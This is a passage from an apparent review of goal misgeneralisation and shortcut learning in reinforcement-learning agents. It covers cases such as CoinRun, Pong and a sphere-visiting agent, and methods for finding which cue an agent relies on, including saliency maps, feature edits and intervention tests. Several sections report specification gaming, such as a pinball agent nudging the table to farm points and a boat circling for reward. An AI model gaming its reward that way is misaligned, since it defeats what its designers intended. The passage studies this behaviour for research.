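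Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could disrupt a neural network for other reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the game that avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but "lazy". A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. This breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball just when the agent has to position itself. The agents did worse here too, although a lazy opponent should be no harder to beat.

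The readable agents were simple to repair. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, along with some inputs that don't matter in Pong, such as colours, and trained the agents again. The new agents averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. The difference in score is much smaller than the variation between runs, so only the altered game showed that the repair had worked.

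Changing the reward also helped, even though the original reward was correct. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, the agents learned to play without relying on the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong case as a goal problem similar to CoinRun, but it fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation less well. The CoinRun agent competently reached the wrong place, while the Pong agent played no better than chance when it couldn't see its opponent. A better name is *shortcut learning*, the broader term for relying on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly say that goal misgeneralisation concerns shortcut rewards, not shortcut policies. Roughly, reaching the end of the level stands in for the goal of getting the coin, while copying the opponent's height stands in for a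 way of hitting the ball.

### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues also describe a case that nobody planned, unlike the coincidences in the mazes, which the experimenters arranged. An agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It earns reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. It can work out the order by trial and error, but in training it often has a partner program that already knows the order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had left.

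In the test, the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so a policy of always following it would have performed as well there as a policy of following it only while the rewards were positive.

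The agent's skill made the result worse, because it navigated well but in the wrong order and so collected many penalties. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place and collected few.

The designers also trained the agent to predict where its partner was relative to itself. They never rewarded it for following the partner, but the prediction task probably made the partner's position easier to use. This mild built-in salience may have contributed to the agent's reliance on the cue.

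A coincidence between a cue and reward can also depend on episode length. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps was enough to change what agents learned. Agents trained this way had met situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

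An agent can even create the new situation itself by improving. In another grid world, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it was so unskilled that chopping more always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long period, until it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every one and could not recover.

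### Which cue does an agent learn?

A designer who knows that two cues are equally good in training still can't tell which one the agent will use. Shah and colleagues say that their account cannot predict this. Which cue the agent uses depends on the learning algorithm and the network, and partly on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts with.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent will tend to learn a substitute that is easier to learn than the intended goal. The substitute might be easier because it relies on simpler features or provides feedback more often. They present this as an expectation rather than a finding, though their experiments give some evidence for it.

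Simplicity seems to explain CoinRun well. An agent can move right from the first step whether or not the coin is in view, but to head for the coin it must recognise the coin and locate it. The maze with the yellow gem is harder to interpret. The agent preferred colour to shape, and colour may be the simpler feature for a network that processes images, but the experiment measured only the preference. It would be circular to infer from this preference that colour is simpler and then use simplicity to explain the preference. Testing the explanation would require a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the result.

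An experiment on the CoinRun agent shows that which cue is simplest may depend on what an output is trained to do. The learning algorithm trains two outputs on top of a shared network, an *actor* that chooses the actions and a *critic* that estimates the return. Langosco and colleagues found that, across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin usually lies. If the actor had used the same cue, the agent should have stayed there or come back, but it walked through and continued to the right in all 114 cases.

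The actor and the critic had therefore learned different cues from the same levels, even though they shared most of a network. A plausible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that they need different information. The actor needs only a direction (right), but the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, and the wall is a good sign of that. If so, the cue an agent has learned may depend on whether we look at its actor or its critic.

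Visibility is another possible explanation. Delfosse and colleagues say their Pong agents relied on the paddle because it is steadier on the screen than the ball, which flickers. They did not test whether the agents would switch to the ball without the flicker, so this remains a conjecture. The ball's small size in the image can't fully explain the behavior either, because the readable agents received the positions of objects as numbers and still used the paddle.

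There is some indirect evidence that networks can learn too little about the ball. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined five agents that learn a simulation of the game and practise inside it. In the simulations, the ball sometimes disappeared or reversed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues suspected that the ball was too small to provide a strong training signal, so they added an extra penalty for errors in the part of the picture that contains it. They then trained new agents inside the improved simulations and tested them in the actual game. For four of the five, the average score rose by 5.8 to 12 points, though all four still lost on average. The fifth stayed at −21. This supports the idea that small objects get neglected, but these networks were trained to predict pictures, and the study did not test whether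 they would rely on the opponent instead of the ball.

An agent might also rely on a cue because it predicts reward early. The keys fit this idea, because the agent always picks up a key before it can open a chest. Langosco and colleagues make the related suggestion that the agent learned to collect keys because this gives more frequent feedback than opening chests. In Pong, however, the agents used the opponent's paddle even though it lags slightly behind the ball and so gives later information. So earliness may help, but it doesn't always determine which cue an agent uses.

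These comparisons involve only a few games, and the cues in them differ in several ways at once. The key appears earlier than the open chest, but it is also a different object in a different place. A proper test would vary one property at a time, for example by making the ball steadier or the coin larger, and count how often agents learn to follow each cue over many training runs.

### Varied levels and restricted inputs

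The most direct remedy is to include training situations in which the cue and the reward don't coincide. Changing 2 per cent of the levels was enough in CoinRun, and longer episodes were enough for the agent that collected shields. For the agent that visits the spheres, its designers have suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that it learns when to follow.

The difficulty is knowing what to vary. CoinRun already had 100,000 levels with different layouts, but in all of them the coin lay at the end. A designer who suspects that the coin's position matters can easily fix the problem, but one who doesn't may add a million more levels with the coin still at the end. Because somebody had already found the problem in Pong, *JAXtari* (2026), a toolkit for modifying Atari games, includes ready-made variations with a lazy opponent and one that moves at random.

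Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having a program search for the revealing levels while the agent trains. The program looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the agent gets, and adds them to the training. In CoinRun, a policy that only runs right has a regret of 0 in an ordinary level and up to 10 in a level with a moved coin. If 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin, its average regret is at most 0.2. But a program that searches for high regret would choose almost only levels with moved coins, and the average would approach 10. The agent would then have to learn to reach the coin to do well.

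They prove that if the agent's regret is small in the worst mixture of levels, it is small in every mixture, including any it meets after training. That guarantee assumes an ideal search. In experiments with generated grid worlds, agents trained on a fixed random mixture misgeneralised. Existing regret-based methods did better, and the more advanced ones did best, but even these produced some agents that pursued the wrong goal.

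The approach also requires a level generator that can move the coin. If the generator could only rearrange obstacles, the approach would find no regret to exploit. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a method in which the agent first trains normally, then continues to learn without rewards in levels where the coin has been moved. According to the paper, the agent generalised to the correct goal. This could help when rewards are hard to provide, but someone still has to supply levels in which the coin is not at the end.

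Restricting the inputs, as in the Pong repair, needs no new levels, and an agent can't steer by an opponent it can't observe. But the designer must know which cue to remove and be able to remove it separately. Removing a cue was easy with a list of objects, which Delfosse and colleagues obtained almost perfectly from the game's memory, but it is much harder when a network learns from raw images. Removing the cue may also take away useful information. The repaired Pong agents could still win by hitting steep shots, but they couldn't react to where the opponent was standing. CoinRun has no single object to delete, because the agent could still run right if the designer removed the wall.

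Shah and colleagues discuss the more cautious option of training several policies that all do well and asking a person when they disagree. If one policy headed for the coin and another for the end of the level, the agent would stop the first time the coin was moved. This fails if every policy learns the same shortcut. And if the agent acts only when all the policies agree, it may ask for help far too often.

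It is not known how often any of this is needed. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens. They would like someone to test agents by varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many cause a failure.

Varied levels also help only if the reward is right in the unusual levels. In CoinRun it is, because the agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their proofs that the reward is right in unusual levels, but acknowledge that it may be wrong in such rare cases. A program that searches for levels with high regret might then lead the agent into situations where the wrong behavior is rewarded, and the agent would learn that behavior.

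## How to find out which cue an agent uses

A designer can't tell from an agent's score which cue it relies on, as CoinRun and Pong showed. Watching ordinary games doesn't help much either, since a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle looks just like one that follows the ball.

People who watch an agent also tend to read a strategy into what it does. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They dropped this explanation after measuring which parts of the picture affected the agent's output.

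### Blurring the picture

A *saliency map* is a picture that shows which parts of an input most affect a network's output. A program can make the map by taking one frame of the game, blurring a small region and running the network again. The blur makes an object's exact position uncertain. A grey square would also hide the object, but the network might respond to the square's edges. If the output changes a lot, the region gets a high score and appears bright on the map. The program then restores the frame and moves on to a region five pixels away.

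The network gives each possible action a number, called a *logit*, and a higher logit makes the action more likely. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of logits for the original frame and $\pi_u(I')$ the list for the blurred one, the region's score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2,$$

or half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that an agent can only move up or down, with logits of 2 and 1, and that blurring its own paddle changes them to 0.5 and 1.5. The score for that region is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 1.25$. The table adds two more regions, also with invented numbers.

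| Blurred region | Logit for up | Logit for down | Saliency score | Probability of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | – | 0.73 |
| Agent's paddle | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Ball | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.025 | 0.67 |
| Displayed score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |

In the last row, blurring the displayed score raises both logits by 1. This makes the region bright even though the agent's choice stays the same, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

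As the ball approached the Pong agent, the saliency map was bright around the agent's paddle and almost dark everywhere else, including around the ball. After the agent hit its winning shot, nearly all the brightness moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine for beating this one opponent. Because the ball and the opponent move predictably, the agent would have little need to check on them in every frame.

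This may be right, but the blur affected only the current frame, and the agent also had a memory of earlier ones. An agent that had been tracking the ball could probably lose sight of it for one frame without changing its action, so the dark ball doesn't show that the agent could play without seeing the ball. In a preliminary test, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the contents of the memory by 1 per cent and found the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that any disturbance might matter most at that moment.

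### Hint pixels

Greydanus and colleagues also tried the method on agents whose cue they had planted. They encoded an expert agent's most likely move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert from frames with correct hints. A control group learned from frames with random hints, so it had to use the game itself.

After three million frames, every agent's average score was at least human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, with the hint pixels bright for the agents trained with correct hints but not for the control agents.

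They then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without the maps, 15 students chose the agent that used the hints, 11 chose the control agent and 5 couldn't tell. With the maps, 8 chose the one that used the hints, 18 chose the control agent and 5 couldn't tell. The students also named the information that each agent mainly used. Before seeing the maps, about two thirds thought the hint-using agent relied on the ball. After seeing them, about two thirds named the hint pixels. Nearly a third still missed the cue, even though the researchers had made it as simple and reliable as possible.

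The researchers could check the maps because they knew where the cue was, but someone examining an ordinary agent doesn't know this in advance.

### Testing what people read into the maps

Some researchers have used saliency maps to explain what their agents had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further test. Some were hard to test. For example, it isn't clear what observation would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

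Atrey and colleagues tested three claims they had drawn from saliency maps of agents playing the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used rewritten versions of the games that let a researcher change the state of play, for instance by moving a wall, and then draw the result as usual. Blurring, by contrast, produces pictures that the game would never draw.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces around above it and scores quickly. The tunnel is bright on the agents' saliency maps, and a popular explanation is that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel grew dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did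 not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not only on its presence. They didn't measure where the ball went, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels, but the map is poor evidence that it did.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to work out how far along its route it should be. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to 0 at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the reward to some degree, usually because the agent died early, so the maps had correctly highlighted the score as relevant. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, even when the agent played much worse. The correlation between the change in brightness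 and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so researchers couldn't use the maps to distinguish a damaging change from a milder one.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent noticed nearby enemies, because they seemed brighter than distant ones on saliency maps. In 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its brightness were weak, and their direction varied from one enemy to another. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern that had suggested the claim was largely an illusion.

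Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an "exploratory" tool, to suggest explanations that researchers then test in other ways. Three claims about two games are too few to show how often the maps mislead. Most experiments on saliency maps use Atari games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), so the wider evidence is also limited.

A map of which regions matter to an agent can look reasonable and still not reveal that the agent will fail, because it doesn't show why those regions matter. Delfosse and colleagues show such a map for a Pong agent of the kind that fails once its opponent is hidden. In the ordinary game, the map seemed consistent with sensible reasons for the agent's move. But an opponent's paddle might be bright because the agent aims its shots past it, or because the agent copies its height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal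 World Model* (2025) calls this shortcut "undetectable", which is too strong, because anyone can detect it by hiding the opponent.

### A pinball player that ignores the flippers

Maps have also led researchers to strategies that they weren't looking for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made maps without blurring anything. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) Their method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, treats the network's output as an amount to share out. Each neuron $j$ passes its share $R_j$ back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

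$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive shares of 4 and 2. The process ends at the pixels, whose shares add up to the original output.

The flippers were dark throughout the game on the maps of an agent that played Atari's Video Pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues then examined the games and found that the agent never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty. It first sent the ball four times through a passage at the top right, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to the left and bounced it through another scoring passage indefinitely. They suggest that a real machine would probably have tilted. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whether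 the designer wanted a high score in this program or a way of playing that would work on a real table.

A record of the agent's actions would be enough to show that it didn't use the flippers. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also infer from the map that the agent seems to track its progress by the icons that appear at the bottom of the screen after each pass. The icons are bright on the map until the fourth pass and then go dark. The displayed score in Amidar is a reason for caution about this inference. To test it, someone could make the fourth icon appear after two passes and see whether the agent moves to the left side early.

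They ran such a test on a program that recognises objects in photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag in a corner, and the map was bright there. Cutting out the tag made the program much less confident that it was looking at a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". These results confirmed that the program was using the tag as a cue, as the map had suggested.

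Inspecting maps for thousands of pictures by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar maps. With it, they found that another network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which they had missed when they looked through the maps themselves.

### Features inside the network

A map of the screen shows where something matters, but not what the network detects there. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a middle layer of a CoinRun agent's network and found patterns of activity, or *features*, that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level.

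This explained some odd mistakes in the estimate. It once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the coin feature responded to a yellow-brown shape in the background, and once fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's own crouching figure.

To check that the buzzsaw feature did what its label suggested, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers no longer received it. In a test on 10,000 levels, the edited agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent before the edit, while its other failures barely changed. This is much better evidence than a map, because it shows that removing the feature damages one ability and has little effect on the others.

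When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit had increased these failures by only about 39 per cent as much, so the network must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws other than this feature. Repeating the edit raised this figure to about 50 per cent before the agent's other abilities suffered.

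Finding a coin feature doesn't show what the agent is heading for, since an agent can detect coins and still run past one that isn't at the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the network should raise its estimate by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimates in training, even though the wall lowers the estimate in the second case. Only a level with a coin and no wall, or a wall and no coin, can tell the two apart.

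The features were also harder to interpret when the agent had trained on few levels. Two researchers judged an average of 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84 per cent for 100,000 levels. Their judgements were subjective and sometimes differed widely, and they could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen. If the trend is real, agents trained with little variety would be the hardest to examine in this way, even though they have the most opportunity to learn coincidental cues.

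### Running an intervention test

An *intervention test* changes one feature of the environment and measures the effect on the agent's behaviour. Hiding the opponent in Pong and moving the coin in CoinRun were both intervention tests.

1. State a claim that a result could contradict. Atrey and colleagues recommend naming the objects that seem to matter, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow. In Pong, the claim could be that the agent copies the height of the opponent's paddle and will therefore put its own paddle in the wrong place if the opponent stands still.
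2. Change the state of the game so that the suspected cue and its rival call for different actions, and check that the agent could still succeed.
3. Make another change of about the same size to something that the claim treats as irrelevant.
4. Measure the behaviour that the claim predicts, such as where the paddle goes. The score alone can fall for many reasons.
5. Repeat the test over many games and several separately trained agents, because two training runs can produce different cues.

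The third step guards against the effects of unnatural inputs. Because of those same effects, a lazy opponent in Pong makes a fairer test than a hidden one. Even a natural-looking change can alter more than the researcher intends. If a researcher moves the player away from one enemy to see whether distance matters, the player may end up next to another. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term from the study of cause and effect.

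Cues can also substitute for each other, as the buzzsaw edit showed. Imagine a Pong agent that can position its paddle by either the ball or the opponent. Invented figures for the share of balls it returns might look like this:

| | Opponent informative | Opponent uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Ball visible** | 95% | 94% |
| **Ball hidden** | 93% | 8% |

Removing one cue at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Only the last cell, where both are removed, shows that the agent needs at least one of them. Blurring one region at a time can miss this too, so both the ball and the opponent could be dark on the map. Each extra cue doubles the number of combinations, so testing ten cues would require 1,024 conditions.

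Agents that remember earlier frames are also harder to test, because they may keep acting on what they saw before the change. Atrey and colleagues say their method would not work well on such agents when changes are repeated.

### Newer methods

Recent work combines maps with interventions from the start. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the relevance of each object's pixels and average the total over 50 fixed frames. The result is each object's share of what they call the agent's attention, which they can follow throughout training.

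Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. Three of the algorithms (QR-DQN, A2C and PPO) reached similar scores of around 400, but the share for the bricks was about 60 per cent with QR-DQN and about 20 per cent with A2C and PPO. They then changed the colour of the bricks. The QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at times during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

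The result from Beylier and colleagues is more encouraging for saliency maps than those of Atrey and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues looked at how brightness changed within a game, while Beylier and colleagues compared averages between groups of agents. An average over many frames may be a better guide to what an agent relies on, though the change of colour was still needed to confirm what the agents relied on here.

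A similar check worked in a version of Pong with two balls, where only one ball affected the reward. The other ball still got some of the agents' attention. In 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both, agents mostly went for the ball that got more of their attention, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. They sometimes went for the ball that didn't affect the reward.

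The third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agents relied more on sensing the position of their joints than on vision. The buttons never moved, so the agents may have used something like muscle memory. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres relied more on seeing the buttons than the original agents did. But these were different agents, and they performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4. The comparison shows that training conditions affect which cues agents learn, but finding out whether the original agents would miss a button that had moved would require testing those agents with moved buttons.

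Experimenters can also intervene during training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool. The experimenters added superficial cues to the prompts and varied how strongly each cue correlated with tasks that needed the tool. Agents learned to choose tools by the cue when the correlation was high, but this shortcut largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80 per cent. The experiments used controlled, synthetic data, so the threshold may well differ in other settings.

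Beylier and colleagues measure shares only for objects they list in advance, so a cue nobody thought of can't appear as a separate entry. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need such a list. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network tracks more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. The autoencoder learns a larger set of features and rebuilds the layer's activity from a few of them at a time, with a penalty for using more. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one quantity, such as the action of a robot's gripper.

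Researchers still have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's features mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of a game-playing agent with human-defined concepts, such as which shape or bucket the agent selected. A match shows that the feature and the concept occur together, but not that the agent uses the feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also alters features, in robot controllers that take in camera images and written instructions. The method finds features that are active around key moments in the robot's movements, then alters them while the robot is working. For example, a feature that is active whenever the gripper closes might help to close it or might merely accompany the movement, and altering the feature can show which is true.

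## What people notice and what agents notice

Researchers can run intervention tests on people as well as on agents. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues redrew a small video game several times, hiding a different kind of information each time, and measured how much longer people took to finish it.

### A game without familiar objects

The player uses the arrow keys to move a figure past spikes and a pink enemy, climb ladders between platforms, pick up a key and take it to a door. Dubey and colleagues asked players to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal. Each version had 120 new players, and all versions had the same reward and shortest route.

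| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (ice cream for spikes, a spike for the key) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured empty space, and platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
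| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players took about 3 minutes both when the researchers turned the whole game on its side, so that the figure fell sideways, and when they reversed the arrow keys.

People used the pictures to guess the rules. In the original game nearly all of them went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were drawn as plain blocks. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players knew where to look. When decoys covered the platforms, players could no longer tell where to look, and the average time to finish the game rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that the general habit of exploring whatever stands out helps people more than knowing what keys and spikes are for.

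In the hardest version, so many players gave up that the researchers raised the payment from \$1 to \$2.25. If the 20-minute average leaves out players who quit, it understates the difficulty.

The full game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Since the only reward came at the end, they used an agent with a curiosity bonus. It needed about 4 million actions, while people needed 3,000. When the researchers replaced the familiar pictures with unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 actions, but the agent still needed about 4 million.

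They then hid particular kinds of information from the agent. Its learning time didn't change significantly when they disguised what the objects were, added decoys or filled the empty space with textures, but it nearly doubled when they made the platforms look different from one another, and the ladders too. They attribute this to the agent's network, which applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, so what it learns about one platform carries over to others that look the same. The network's design therefore already contained one of the assumptions people bring to a game, that things that look alike behave alike.

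This comparison is weaker than the one between groups of people. The agent's results are averages over five successful training runs, so they wouldn't show whether a change made more runs fail. Five runs may also be too few to detect a moderate effect.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in the empty space around a robot and a princess. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players made much the same mistake as the CoinRun agent by heading for where the reward usually is.

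### Making Atari games easier

The curiosity-driven agent learned each version from scratch, so the new pictures could not disrupt earlier learning. Blüml and colleagues studied what happens when a game changes after training. They made more than 224 variations covering over 33 Atari games, including the lazy opponent in Pong. Most are meant to make the game easier, because an agent that fails at a harder game may lack the skill for it.

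To check that the changes made games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was new. The researchers still count all 15 changes as simplifications, which is hard to accept for Ms. Pac-Man. They suggest that the players may have been tired or may have learned a route that didn't suit the new maze.

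The table shows typical scores before and after some of these changes. DQN estimates the return from each action, as Osei's robot did, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The researchers also tested three variants of DQN. All the agents had trained only on the original games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
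| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

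To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, $R$, from each score, $M$, and calculate the relative change:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO scores 38.6 points above random play in the original game and 5.6 points above it in the modified one, a fall of 85 per cent. IMPALA's margin over random play falls by 10 per cent, and people's grows by 55 per cent. These percentages measure how much performance changed, not how good it was. In the modified game, PPO still plays about as well as people played the original, and IMPALA plays far better than that.

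IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more. The researchers also tested agents that receive the positions and types of objects instead of a picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but many rule changes did affect them. The best of these agents used decision trees, like the readable Pong agents, and lost less than 30 per cent in nine games.

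The zeros in Kangaroo are harder to interpret than the results in Pong. The player is a mother kangaroo who scores by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys makes the game safe, but also removes a source of points. Blüml and colleagues say that the agents had put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. If so, the zeros may be partly due to the game rewarding punching, rather than to the agents learning the wrong cue.

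The results are weak evidence about a typical change, because Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes from those that hurt most of the agents and that they expected people to cope with. In their larger set of changes, some scores rose. Freezing the flying enemies in Star Gunner raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244. The human players also all played the original game first, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. The fivefold increases in Kangaroo and Frostbite are probably too large for practice alone to explain, but a group that kept playing the original would have shown how much it contributed.

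The two experiments suggest that appearance matters to people and agents at different times. Familiar pictures help a person new to a game, while an untrained agent learns about as quickly from unfamiliar ones. A new colour can ruin a trained agent's play while barely affecting a person's.

### Four explanations of unexpected behaviour

People tend to explain the boat race or CoinRun in one of four ways. The boat race's reward was flawed but CoinRun's was correct, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

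Some people blame the designer. They argue that a learning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour earns the most programmed reward, and that the designer specified a reward that was higher for the odd behaviour than for the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues explain specification gaming this way. The explanation fits the boat, which scored more by circling than it could have by finishing.

The explanation that the agent was given a wrong instruction doesn't fit CoinRun as well, because the reward was never higher for running past the coin than for touching it. It is fair to criticize the designer for not moving the coin in the training levels, but the agent still wasn't told to run right. If the training levels are part of the specification and every missing level counts as a wrong instruction, nothing could disprove the explanation, because one can always name a level that the designer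 left out.

Another explanation is that agents lack background knowledge. People recognise a loophole because they know things that the reward leaves out, such as what a race is for. An agent that learns from scratch has only its observations and rewards, so it cannot tell a loophole from a legitimate strategy. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues support the claim that people rely on background knowledge, at least in simple games.

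Knowing all about racing would probably not have stopped the boat from circling, however, because an agent trained to score points would still score more that way. Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions in a task instead of exploiting them. Such agents would need both the relevant knowledge and a reason to act on it.

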